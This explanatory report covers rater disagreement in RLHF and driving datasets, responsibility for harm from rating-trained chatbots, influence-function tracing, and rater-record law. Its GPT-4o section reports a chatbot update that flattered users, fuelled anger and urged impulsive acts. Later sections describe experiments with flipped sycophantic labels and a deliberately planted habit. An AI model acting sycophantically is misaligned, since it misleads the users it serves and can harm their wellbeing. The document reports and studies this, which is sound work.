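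Even so, the choice of clips put the fixed rules at a disadvantage. The researchers had looked for segments in which those rules gave a human driver a low score, and most of that driving turned out to be reasonable. The result shows that context matters when good driving breaks a rule, but not how much better DriveJudge would be on a random sample of journeys.

### Several acceptable actions

*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), also from Nvidia, lets annotators approve more than one response to a scene. The researchers used an image generator to add objects from a list of 50, such as a dog, a pothole or a plastic bag, to 29 photographs of roads. Annotators then listed the acceptable actions, each combining a speed choice with a steering choice. If a dog is on the left of the lane, the car should move to the right. A dark stain on the road needs no change of course, although it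 may look much like a pothole. A driving model's answer is correct if it matches any of the acceptable actions.

Three annotators independently labelled 1,768 images and produced identical lists of actions for 78.5% of them. This measure is strict, because one extra action on one person's list counts as a disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.825.

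| Added object | Images with any disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Fallen or misplaced objects | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazards, such as potholes | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Objects blocking the whole lane | 16.6% | 0.783 |
| Harmless objects | 16.3% | 0.771 |

Annotators disagreed most about road hazards because a careful driver might continue slowly in the lane, steer round the hazard or stop. They discussed all 380 disputed images and settled on a final list for each. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, gave an acceptable answer for 79% of the road hazards but only 65% of fallen or misplaced objects, on which people agreed more. Disagreement between annotators is therefore a poor guide to which kinds of image this model gets wrong most often.

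The final lists, like Waymo's three paths, allow several good answers, but they do not show who objected to what. If two annotators accept steering round a pothole and the third considers it dangerous, the discussion must end with the action either on or off the list.

### What is lost when ambiguous scenes are removed?

Tang, Cui and colleagues chose their original 29 scenes partly because a person could decide on the right action in them, and they avoided dense queues and traffic lights that would determine the answer. Annotators still disagreed on more than a fifth of the images, and the team kept these 380 disputed images in the test. Sun, Zheng and colleagues left out Waymo scenes with obvious uncertainty about what would happen next.

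In DriveJudge, Sun, Xie and colleagues used a different dataset, DriveCritic, to test whether their judge could pick the better of two plans. GPT-4 had chosen the better plan in each pair, and people had checked its choices. The researchers reviewed the pairs by hand and removed those with no clear winner, for example when one car crept forward and the other stayed still, and both were safe. This reduced the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862 and the training set from 4,564 to 3,597.

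If two plans are equally good, a label that names one as the winner is arbitrary, and a judge should not be marked wrong for choosing the other. That is a good reason to remove such pairs, but the results then cover only the pairs that remain. DriveJudge chose the preferred plan in 82.8% of these, against 76.3% for an earlier judge and 56.5% for the fixed rules. If it had done no better than a coin flip on the 304 removed pairs, its accuracy on the full set would have been about 74%.

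The missing pairs could also have been used to train the judge to recognise when either plan is acceptable. A judge trained only on pairs with a clear winner may score creeping forward slightly higher than waiting, even when both are acceptable. That hardly matters in a test, but the researchers suggest using DriveJudge as a reward, and training can turn a small difference in reward into a strong preference for one action. A third label, "equally good", would keep these pairs in the data without marking either plan as better.

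Leaving out scenes with an uncertain future is a greater loss. A car on the road has to handle them, such as when a child stands at the kerb and may run out. If a test contains only scenes in which the right action is clear, a high score is weak evidence of how the software behaves when it is unclear.

Some ambiguous scenes also involve a choice about risk. Suppose three of five raters would stop for a child and two would slow down and continue. All five may see the same danger and differ only in how much delay they would accept to reduce it. Removing the scene hides this choice from the developer, but the car will still have to either stop or continue. The developer could instead keep the votes and report results separately for clear and disputed scenes. Disputed examples may also be useful in training, as they were in Gooding and Mansoor's experiment with text summaries.

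### Research datasets and cars on the road

These are all research datasets and do not show how companies train the cars they put on the road. Waymo's paper explains how outside teams can use its ratings but does not say whether Waymo uses them to train its own taxis.

Drivers give feedback on a self-driving car when they take over from it. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), whose team included researchers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used such takeovers in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find situations in which driving style matters. From these they built a set of 4,489 clips of assertive human driving, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. The model received a higher reward the closer its plan came to what the human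 driver had done.

Five professional annotators then compared plans from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. In 75% of comparisons, they judged that the new plan matched the assertive style at least as well as the old one. The researchers had picked 199 test clips in which the original model was far from that style, which left a lot of room for improvement. They asked about style and averaged the five annotators' answers, so the 75% figure does not show whether any annotator thought the new plans less safe. The researchers tested the model only on recorded scenes and in simulation, and they do not report that Li Auto installed it in customers' cars.

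## Who is responsible when a system trained on many people's ratings does harm?

Once a company releases a system trained on ratings, a judgement the raters disagreed on can affect people who had no part in it. Suppose three clinicians score two chatbot replies to an invented message from a person in crisis, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They give reply A scores of 1, 3 and 5, and all three give reply B a 2. The developer averages the scores, which gives A a 3 and B a 2, so training makes replies like A more likely. Months later, the chatbot sends such a reply to a real person, who comes to harm.

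The case is hypothetical, but the psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* did disagree about replies of this kind. The paper describes averaged labels as "arithmetic compromises".

### Who decided what

| Who | What they decided |
|---|---|
| Author of the instructions | What each score means, and whether a clinician can flag a reply as dangerous |
| The three clinicians | Their own scores |
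| The firm that hired them | Whom to hire, how long they get for each reply, and what happens to people who disagree with the others |
| The developer | To average the scores, to train on the result, and how to test the chatbot |
| The organisation that deployed it | To offer the chatbot to people in crisis, and whether staff would watch the conversations |
| The user | What to write, and whether to act on the reply |

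At least three parties could have changed the outcome by deciding differently. If the developer had ranked replies by their lowest score, B would have won, with a lowest score of 2 against 1. Nvidia's rule for HelpSteer2, which dropped pairs with scores more than two points apart, would have kept the comparison out of training. The people who wrote the instructions could have had any reply with a 1 sent to a senior clinician, and the deploying organisation could have directed people in crisis to a human counsellor.

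The user belongs in the table because their choices helped lead to the harm, but that is a weak reason to blame them. A person in crisis may be unable to judge advice, and the organisation offered them the chatbot because they needed help.

### Many hands

Nobody in the table made all the decisions behind the harmful reply. Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" in a 1996 essay on computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) quotes her explanation that the most obvious causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making".

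Nissenbaum started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. In a large organisation, different people may meet these two conditions. The clinician who gave A a 5 helped to cause the result, but was not at fault if the score was careful and honest. A manager who allowed two minutes per reply may have been at fault, but is several steps away from the harm.

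Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system. Different teams may define the task, collect the data, train the model and monitor it, and many developers start with a model that another company trained. Developers can also excuse a mistake as statistically normal. If a skin-cancer detector has an expected accuracy of 94%, its developer can say that any particular misdiagnosis was one of the expected 6%. Our developer could likewise say, truthfully, that every chatbot sends some bad replies, but that wouldn't explain why training favoured A over B.

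Part of the problem is poor records. Cooper and colleagues call the tracing of such harms an "addressable technical challenge". In our case the first step is easy, because anyone with the three scores and the averaging rule can quickly work out why A won. But records do not determine how to divide the blame.

An organisation can be held accountable for a harm before anyone has decided how to divide the blame. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to a forum, such as an oversight committee, that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. The accountable party may be the one that can explain what happened, or the one that can afford to pay, even if another party is more at fault.

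On this view, the developer is the obvious party to answer for A's win, because it chose the averaging rule and could see the separate scores. The deploying organisation has to answer for offering the chatbot to people in crisis. If the developer had sold it for homework help and forbidden medical use, the deploying organisation should answer most of the questions. The developer should answer most of them if it had advertised the chatbot as safe for people in crisis without disclosing the disagreement.

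### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made a more radical argument: for some harms by learning machines, nobody can justly take the blame, however good the records are. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
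2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator answers for normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine does not work as specified.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its settings since delivery. Matthias adds that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so errors are a necessary part of it and not just a product flaw. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas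 of responsibility cannot close.

The third step fits our chatbot less well than the lift. Lodoen and Orchard explain that RLHF takes place before a model is available for general use. If the developer doesn't change the model after that, it could have tested the same version that harmed the user. Matthias also argues that nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, and can only infer it by trying out inputs. That is still largely a problem for anyone who wants to know every reply in advance, but a developer can test the model on thousands of crisis messages before release.

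Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that a machine has no standing to act on its own behalf, so whoever gives it a task remains answerable for how it is done. On this view, the developer is responsible because it chose the data, the rule for combining ratings and when to release the system, even though it did not choose the harmful reply. It also had full control over the decision to rely on an unpredictable process.

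This reply is particularly strong in our case because one of three experts had warned the developer by giving A the lowest possible score. The developer could not have predicted the chatbot's exact words, but it could have predicted that some clinicians would consider replies like A dangerous. Matthias makes a similar point in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly explain their dangers.

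A responsibility gap would be more plausible if the developer had removed every disputed reply, tested the chatbot on 50,000 crisis messages, told the deploying organisation about the remaining risk, and set up a quick route to a human counsellor. If the chatbot still sent one harmful reply, it might be unfair to blame anybody. Matthias describes a similar case without a learning machine, in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance.

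But the lost rover harmed no bystander. If nobody answers for the chatbot, the user bears the harm, despite having had no say in how much risk was acceptable. The developer and the deploying organisation can still owe that person an explanation and compensation, even if neither deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

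### The moral crumple zone

People are sometimes quick to blame the wrong person when a system fails. In a highly automated system, this can be the nearest human, even if they had little control over the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame while the technology keeps its good reputation.

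Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed "human error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a pipe that later clogged.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

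After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the woman. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which might have stopped it in time.

Elish chose these three well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often it happens. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer and its software. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the press reported the story only after months of investigation. A crumple zone is more likely when the public wants an answer at once and the operator could see that something was wrong.

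A person with little control can still be at fault for what they did control. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Bad design shouldn't excuse every operator, so an investigator has to ask what each one could see and do at the time.

Some of the people involved with the chatbot could be blamed in the same way as the pilot. The deploying organisation may have asked one counsellor to watch 200 conversations at once. If the counsellor missed the harmful reply, a report could list "inadequate human supervision" as the cause, although nobody could have read everything in time. The clinician who gave A a 5 is also easy to blame, because a journalist could write in a headline that an expert approved the reply. But that clinician approved a different reply to an invented message, and never saw the conversation that ended in harm.

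An article on AIhub adds that the people who absorb the blame also prevent failures by correcting the system day after day, and that the system gets the credit for being reliable. Our counsellor might have caught 50 bad replies that month, and the organisation might have counted all 50 conversations as successes for the chatbot.

### Should raters answer for the result?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. In this case, the clinician who gave A a 1 had already chosen the lowest score. If the one who gave a 3 had given a 1 instead, A would still have beaten B with an average of 2.33. Only the clinician who gave a 5 could have made B win, and only by giving A a 1.

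That clinician had some influence over the result, but did not know the other scores or how the developer would combine them. The clinician may not even have known that the scores would be used to train a public chatbot rather than test a prototype. An honest 5 was also a reasonable answer to the question on the form. If the instructions said "rate how supportive the reply is", 5 could be the right score for a warm but dangerous reply. Lodoen and Orchard note that unclear instructions can bias feedback systematically, and whoever writes the instructions is better placed than any rater to prevent that.

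Raters have a better excuse in what they did not know and could not control than in how little each of them contributed. If the developer collected 30,000 scores, one clinician's 5 was a tiny part of the data. But if a small contribution were enough to excuse someone, it would also excuse 1,000 people who each knowingly contributed a thousandth of a serious harm.

Pay and job security matter for the same reason. If a firm drops raters who often disagree with the majority, a clinician who thinks A is dangerous has a reason to give it a 3. Munir and colleagues argue that failures often blamed on raters' subjectivity actually result from how institutions design the work. A contractor who clicks at random is still responsible for doing the job dishonestly, and one who deliberately picks harmful replies, knowing that they will train a crisis chatbot, shares the blame for any harm that results.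 In both cases, the developer still has to explain why its checks did not catch the contractor.

A clinician may also bear more responsibility than an untrained crowd worker, because a clinician can recognise a dangerous reply. A clinician who saw the danger but ignored a button for reporting it would be at fault. If the form had no such button, the clinician could only give a low score, as one of them did.

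It is clearer that people are not responsible for involuntary brain signals, such as error-related potentials, because they cannot control them. The researchers decided what the decoder would count as an error and how much reward to attach to it. The person wearing the EEG cap can still be responsible for voluntary acts, such as looking at a phone after agreeing to watch the robot. But if a developer treats the absence of an error signal as approval, it may later say that the wearer "did not object" and so blame them for a judgement they never made.

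### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of the update, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figure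 for how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Most pre-release tests looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. If people reward flattery, a trial like this can make a flattering model look like an improvement. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

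The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear to OpenAI from early use, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. User feedback had also helped to cause the problem. That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that releasing the update had been the wrong call and that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It did not shift the blame for harm onto its users, which Cooper and colleagues warn can happen when users help to build a system. OpenAI's position matches the reply to Matthias, since the company accepted responsibility for how it used the ratings even though it had not chosen any individual response. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and an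 unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release.

OpenAI's explanation met only part of Bovens's standard for accountability. OpenAI chose what to disclose, and the account does not describe any outside body that could question the company or impose a penalty. The account also does not name anyone who approved the release. A company can reasonably take collective responsibility, and naming one employee might only have created a crumple zone. But an outsider cannot tell who had the authority to overrule the testers, or how strongly the testers objected.

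### Tracing behaviour back to feedback

Could OpenAI have found the particular ratings that taught the model to flatter? An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models:

influence of d = −∇L × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(d)

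Here d is one comparison from the training data, and ∇ℓ(d) describes how the model's error on d varies with its settings. ∇L does the same for a separate set of comparisons that the investigator trusts. H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, adjusts for the effect of the other training data. If the influence is positive, giving d more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. Removing d from a dataset of n comparisons changes its weight by −1/n, so the trusted-set error should change by about −1/n times the influence.

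Min and colleagues trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one test they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Influence scores distinguished the reversed labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy.

They then looked for errors in the original data. People checked the 100 labels that seemed to do the most damage, along with 100 random ones:

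| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This makes influence functions useful for deciding which labels to check first. But 38 of the 100 flagged labels were correct, so a developer should not delete or reverse flagged labels automatically. The scores also depend on the trusted set. Min and colleagues used one that favoured concise answers, and when they took the set from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUC fell to 0.62. In our case, an investigator would have to choose comparisons that show how a chatbot should answer a person in crisis, and the clinicians disagreed about this. The comparison of A and B could look harmful if the set were written by the clinician who gave A a 1, but helpful if it were written by the one who gave A a 5.

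An influence score for that comparison would also apply to the averaged label, so if the developer had kept only the average, nobody could trace the result to a clinician. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, show one way to keep more of the reasoning. A language model classifies features of the prompt and replies, then fixed rules turn these classifications into a verdict on each reply and a preference between them. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored steps. They point out that a reproducible label can still rest on a wrong classification, and that a derivation explains only the label, not what a chatbot later does with it.

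Min and colleagues studied the reward model, but the chatbot's policy is trained in a later step. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether similar methods could trace a policy's behaviour to its own training outputs. Nautiyal taught a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", partly by giving extra reward to some outputs that contained it. A closely matched earlier experiment showed that the rewarded outputs helped cause the habit, because retraining without them made it 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other outputs made no difference.

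The tracing methods had trouble finding what taught the model its habit. In two of three training runs, ranking training steps only by the size of the change they made worked as well as or better than the best method that looked for the habit. Results for individual outputs were unstable too. With one trained model, a method appeared to pick out the relevant outputs, but it no longer did clearly better than chance when Nautiyal generated a new sample from the same model. This was one small model with an artificial habit, which should have been easier to trace than a chatbot's manner. Nautiyal also cites research by Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy spread so widely through preference data that filtering it out would remove much of the dataset. A chatbot's flattery may therefore not come from any small set of ratings.

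Retraining is a more direct test. Our developer could retrain the chatbot using the lowest score instead of the average, then send both versions the user's message 1,000 times. If the original gave a harmful reply 30 times and the new version 10 times, that would be good evidence that averaging tripled the risk. It would not show that averaging caused the reply this user received, because the new version sometimes gives a harmful reply too. The developer can still explain why it averaged a 1, a 3 and a 5 without using an influence score.

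## What must developers record and disclose about their raters?

A developer can explain why it averaged scores of 1, 3 and 5 only if it still has all three. As of December 2026, none of the laws below requires a developer to keep every score or calculate how often its raters agreed. Some of these laws would let a regulator or court demand whatever records exist.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August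 2030.

The current rules on training data, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, will require developers to have suitable practices for preparing data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation", and for stating their assumptions about what the data measure. If the crisis chatbot from the previous section counted as high-risk, an inspector could question its developer's assumption that a score for "supportive" replies measures good crisis advice.

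But Article 10 sets no minimum number of raters or level of agreement. It requires data to be as free of errors as possible but does not distinguish errors from dissenting opinions, so a developer could even cite it as a reason to delete the clinician's rating of 1. It also requires the data to suit the people on whom the system will be used, but has no similar rule about who rates it.

According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, developers must keep a technical file that covers labelling procedures, data cleaning, what the system is designed to optimise and the reasons for key design choices. A developer could accurately write "Three clinicians scored each reply, and we averaged the scores" without disclosing that one reply's scores were 1, 3 and 5. The file is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, not the public. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

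Regulators may be able to get more than the file. The 2026 regulation allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to inspect the companies it supervises, copy their data and order them to retain records. An inspector with the individual scores could calculate agreement between raters within minutes. But an order to retain records cannot bring back scores the developer has already deleted.

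Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system in use, such as the counsellor who watched the chatbot's conversations, be able to understand its limits and override or stop it. Nobody has to tell them where the raters disagreed, although this could help them decide what to watch. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* recommends human review or more cautious system behaviour for the kinds of conversation on which experts disagree most.

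According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for an explanation of a decision that was based on a high-risk system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer what role the hiring software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer would not have to say who rated the training examples, and might not know.

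artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which the postponement left alone. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet.

Many systems trained on ratings fall outside Article 10. Self-driving cars come under vehicle law, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery, including many robots, to a similar arrangement. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk unless someone intends it for a high-risk use. Since August 2025, its developer has separately had to document where training data came from and how it was filtered, but the required contents do not mention raters or their agreement.

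### Could an injured person demand the ratings?

The EU's revised product liability rules could bring rating records into court. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

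Suppose the person harmed by the crisis chatbot sues its developer. The case could go like this:

1. The person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversation and a medical report.
2. The person asks the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the developer fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
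4. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

The directive does not mention ratings, but it treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so the scores for replies to people in crisis would seem relevant. A court might refuse a request for all the developer's scores as disproportionate, but a request for the scores on crisis messages, the raters' instructions and the averaging rule would have a better chance.

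A presumption also applies in technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult, even after disclosure, the person needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. This could matter for a chatbot, because researchers still have trouble tracing a reply to particular ratings.

The clinician's rating of 1 would count against a developer who argued that nobody could have discovered the danger with the scientific knowledge available, a defence the directive allows. It would not prove that the chatbot was defective, because it was one expert's opinion of a different reply. The developer also could not pay less by blaming the clinician who gave a 5, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person.

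The directive covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and does not require anyone to create or keep rating records. A developer that deletes individual scores therefore has fewer damaging documents to hand over, but it could also have less evidence to rebut a presumption. Claims may come years after a product's release, because the right to compensation generally lasts ten years.

### State laws in the US

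Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to disclose who their raters were or how often the raters agreed. SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report covering its intended uses and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on safety frameworks and incident reports.

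An earlier California law, AB 2013, comes closer by requiring developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including the types of labels and whether they cleaned or modified the data. But a developer can list "human preference rankings" as a type of label without publishing the rating instructions, the number of raters or any of their votes.

### Emotions and brain data

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The ban could affect a company that pays raters to watch a robot and rewards the robot when a camera classifies them as happy. It is less clear whether the ban covers detecting error-related potentials, because noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion. The Act does not cover systems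 built solely for scientific research, so the laboratory experiments described earlier could continue.

Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Colorado and California did so in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. The details matter for raters:

- Colorado's law covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, and it excludes people acting as employees. A paid rater whose EEG trains a robot is probably not protected.
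- California's law does cover workers, who can ask a business to show them their data or delete it. But it excludes information inferred from "nonneural" data, and a company might argue that this exempts fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through one of its headsets. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology that calls for explicit consent and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity.

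These measures mainly give people control over their data. They do not require a decoder to reach a set accuracy before a developer uses its output as a reward, so a rater could fully consent to a recording and still have their opinion decoded incorrectly.

### What developers disclose in practice

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT shows how much a developer can publish about its raters. It describes a team of about 40 contractors and the test used to select them. It also includes extracts from their instructions, the results of a voluntary survey of their backgrounds, and the rate at which they agreed with one another.

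Anthropic's 2026 system card describes crowd workers' tasks in general terms, but a list of tasks does not show how many people chose between answers, what instructions they had or how often they agreed. The number of contractors on some OpenAI projects became public because Cox saw an internal document. These examples show that disclosure varies widely when the law lets developers decide what to disclose. They do not prove that developers in general have become more secretive, because a research paper, a safety report and a news story are not directly comparable.

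Research papers often leave out the same information. Most major RLHF papers, for example, don't report agreement statistics. Munir and colleagues found that datasets frequently reduce raters' identities to two genders or a few broad racial categories. They started with 30,897 conference papers and kept the 346 in which labelling was a substantial part of the work. Papers that treat labelling as a side issue probably report even less about their raters.

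### A record that an outsider could check

What would a developer need to keep? For the comparison between chatbot replies A and B, a useful record might contain the following invented entries:

| Part of the record | Example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | A: 1, 3, 5; B: 2, 2, 2; a code for each clinician | How often the clinicians agree, and whether one is always stricter |
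| Instructions | "Rate how supportive the reply is", with the date of every change | Whether the scores measure safety at all |
| Origin of the item | Which model wrote the replies, their order on the screen, and any suggested score | Whether the order or a suggestion influenced the scores |
| Repeated items | The second clinician gave A a 3 in March and a 4 in May | How stable each clinician's scores are |
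| Rater background | Psychiatrist, ten years in practice, puts avoiding harm first | Which professional views are missing |
| Aggregation rule | The reply with the higher average wins | Whether another rule would have picked B |
| Discarded items | 412 pairs, with their scores and the reason for removal | Whether filtering made agreement look better |
| Decoder accuracy | Not used here; for EEG, the rates of missed errors and false alarms | How often the reward contradicts the person's own judgement |

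Some of these entries exist only if the developer plans for them before the rating starts. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Position*, list what a dataset needs for four checks:

- To find answers with no real opinion behind them, it needs the same items in more than one session.
- To find preferences that depend on wording, it needs equivalent items in different words.
- To catch people who save effort by picking whichever answer comes first, it needs a random order of presentation.
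- To find out whether groups of raters understand "helpful" differently, it needs information about the raters and several items that test the same quality.

Developers should record which model produced each item, because agreement among raters can change with the model. In the psychiatrists' study, scores for boundaries lay 0.921 points from their average when GPT-5 had written the reply, and 0.758 when Grok-4 had. The models answered different prompts, so the gap may not be due to the models alone. Still, developers should not assume that an agreement figure for an older chatbot applies to a newer one.

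Information about how raters judge is more useful than their demographics, which explained little of the variation in strictness that Saakyan and colleagues measured. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* proposes asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating. A developer could then see whether everyone who gave A a high score puts emotional support first. Experts would also find it harder to invent a philosophy afterwards to justify a careless score.

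The list of discarded items matters because filtering can raise agreement sharply, as it did in HelpSteer2-Preference. Nvidia published agreement figures from before and after filtering. If a developer published only the figures from after filtering, readers would not know how much its raters had disagreed.

An outsider assessing a decoder would need separate accuracy rates for errors and correct actions, not just one overall figure, measured on people whose data did not train the decoder. Developers should also record who decided which actions were errors, since it may not have been the person wearing the cap.

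### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Developers can measure agreement with relatively few extra judgements. Suppose a developer collects 30,000 comparisons with one rater each. It could pick 1,000 at random for two more raters to judge, and show another 400 to their original raters a second time. That adds 2,400 judgements, or 8%. If 80% of the raters' second answers matched their first, the margin of error on that figure would be about 4 percentage points.

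A random sample would include few comparisons on rare but dangerous topics. If 2% of all comparisons concerned suicide, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them. The developer should therefore collect extra ratings on such topics and report rater agreement on them separately, since high overall agreement could hide serious disagreement there.

Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing everything. Replacing names with codes may not hide who the raters are. Four age bands, three gender options and five ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so in a team of 40 many people would be the only one with theirs. A colleague could look up how they rated answers about abortion or religion. Raters who expect this may give less candid ratings.

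EU law makes it harder to share some of this information with an auditor. The 2026 regulation lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A developer that relied on this permission could publish results for whole groups, but an outsider could not recalculate them from individual records. Explicit consent might allow more sharing, although a worker who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

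Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Detailed instructions reveal how a company wants its product to behave, and a competitor could use ranked answers to train its own model. These are good reasons to keep the full dataset private, but disclosing the number of raters, the aggregation rule or the level of agreement would give a competitor little to copy.

The product liability directive offers a possible model for the rest. Trade secrets are still subject to disclosure under the directive, but courts can take measures to keep them confidential. A developer could similarly publish a summary and let an independent auditor inspect the individual labels under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could recalculate the published agreement figures and check whether discarding items changed them.

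Brain recordings are harder to handle this way, because they may reveal far more about a rater than their opinion of a robot. A developer could keep only the decoder's outputs and delete the EEG. That would protect the rater, but an auditor could no longer test whether a better decoder would have given the robot a different reward.
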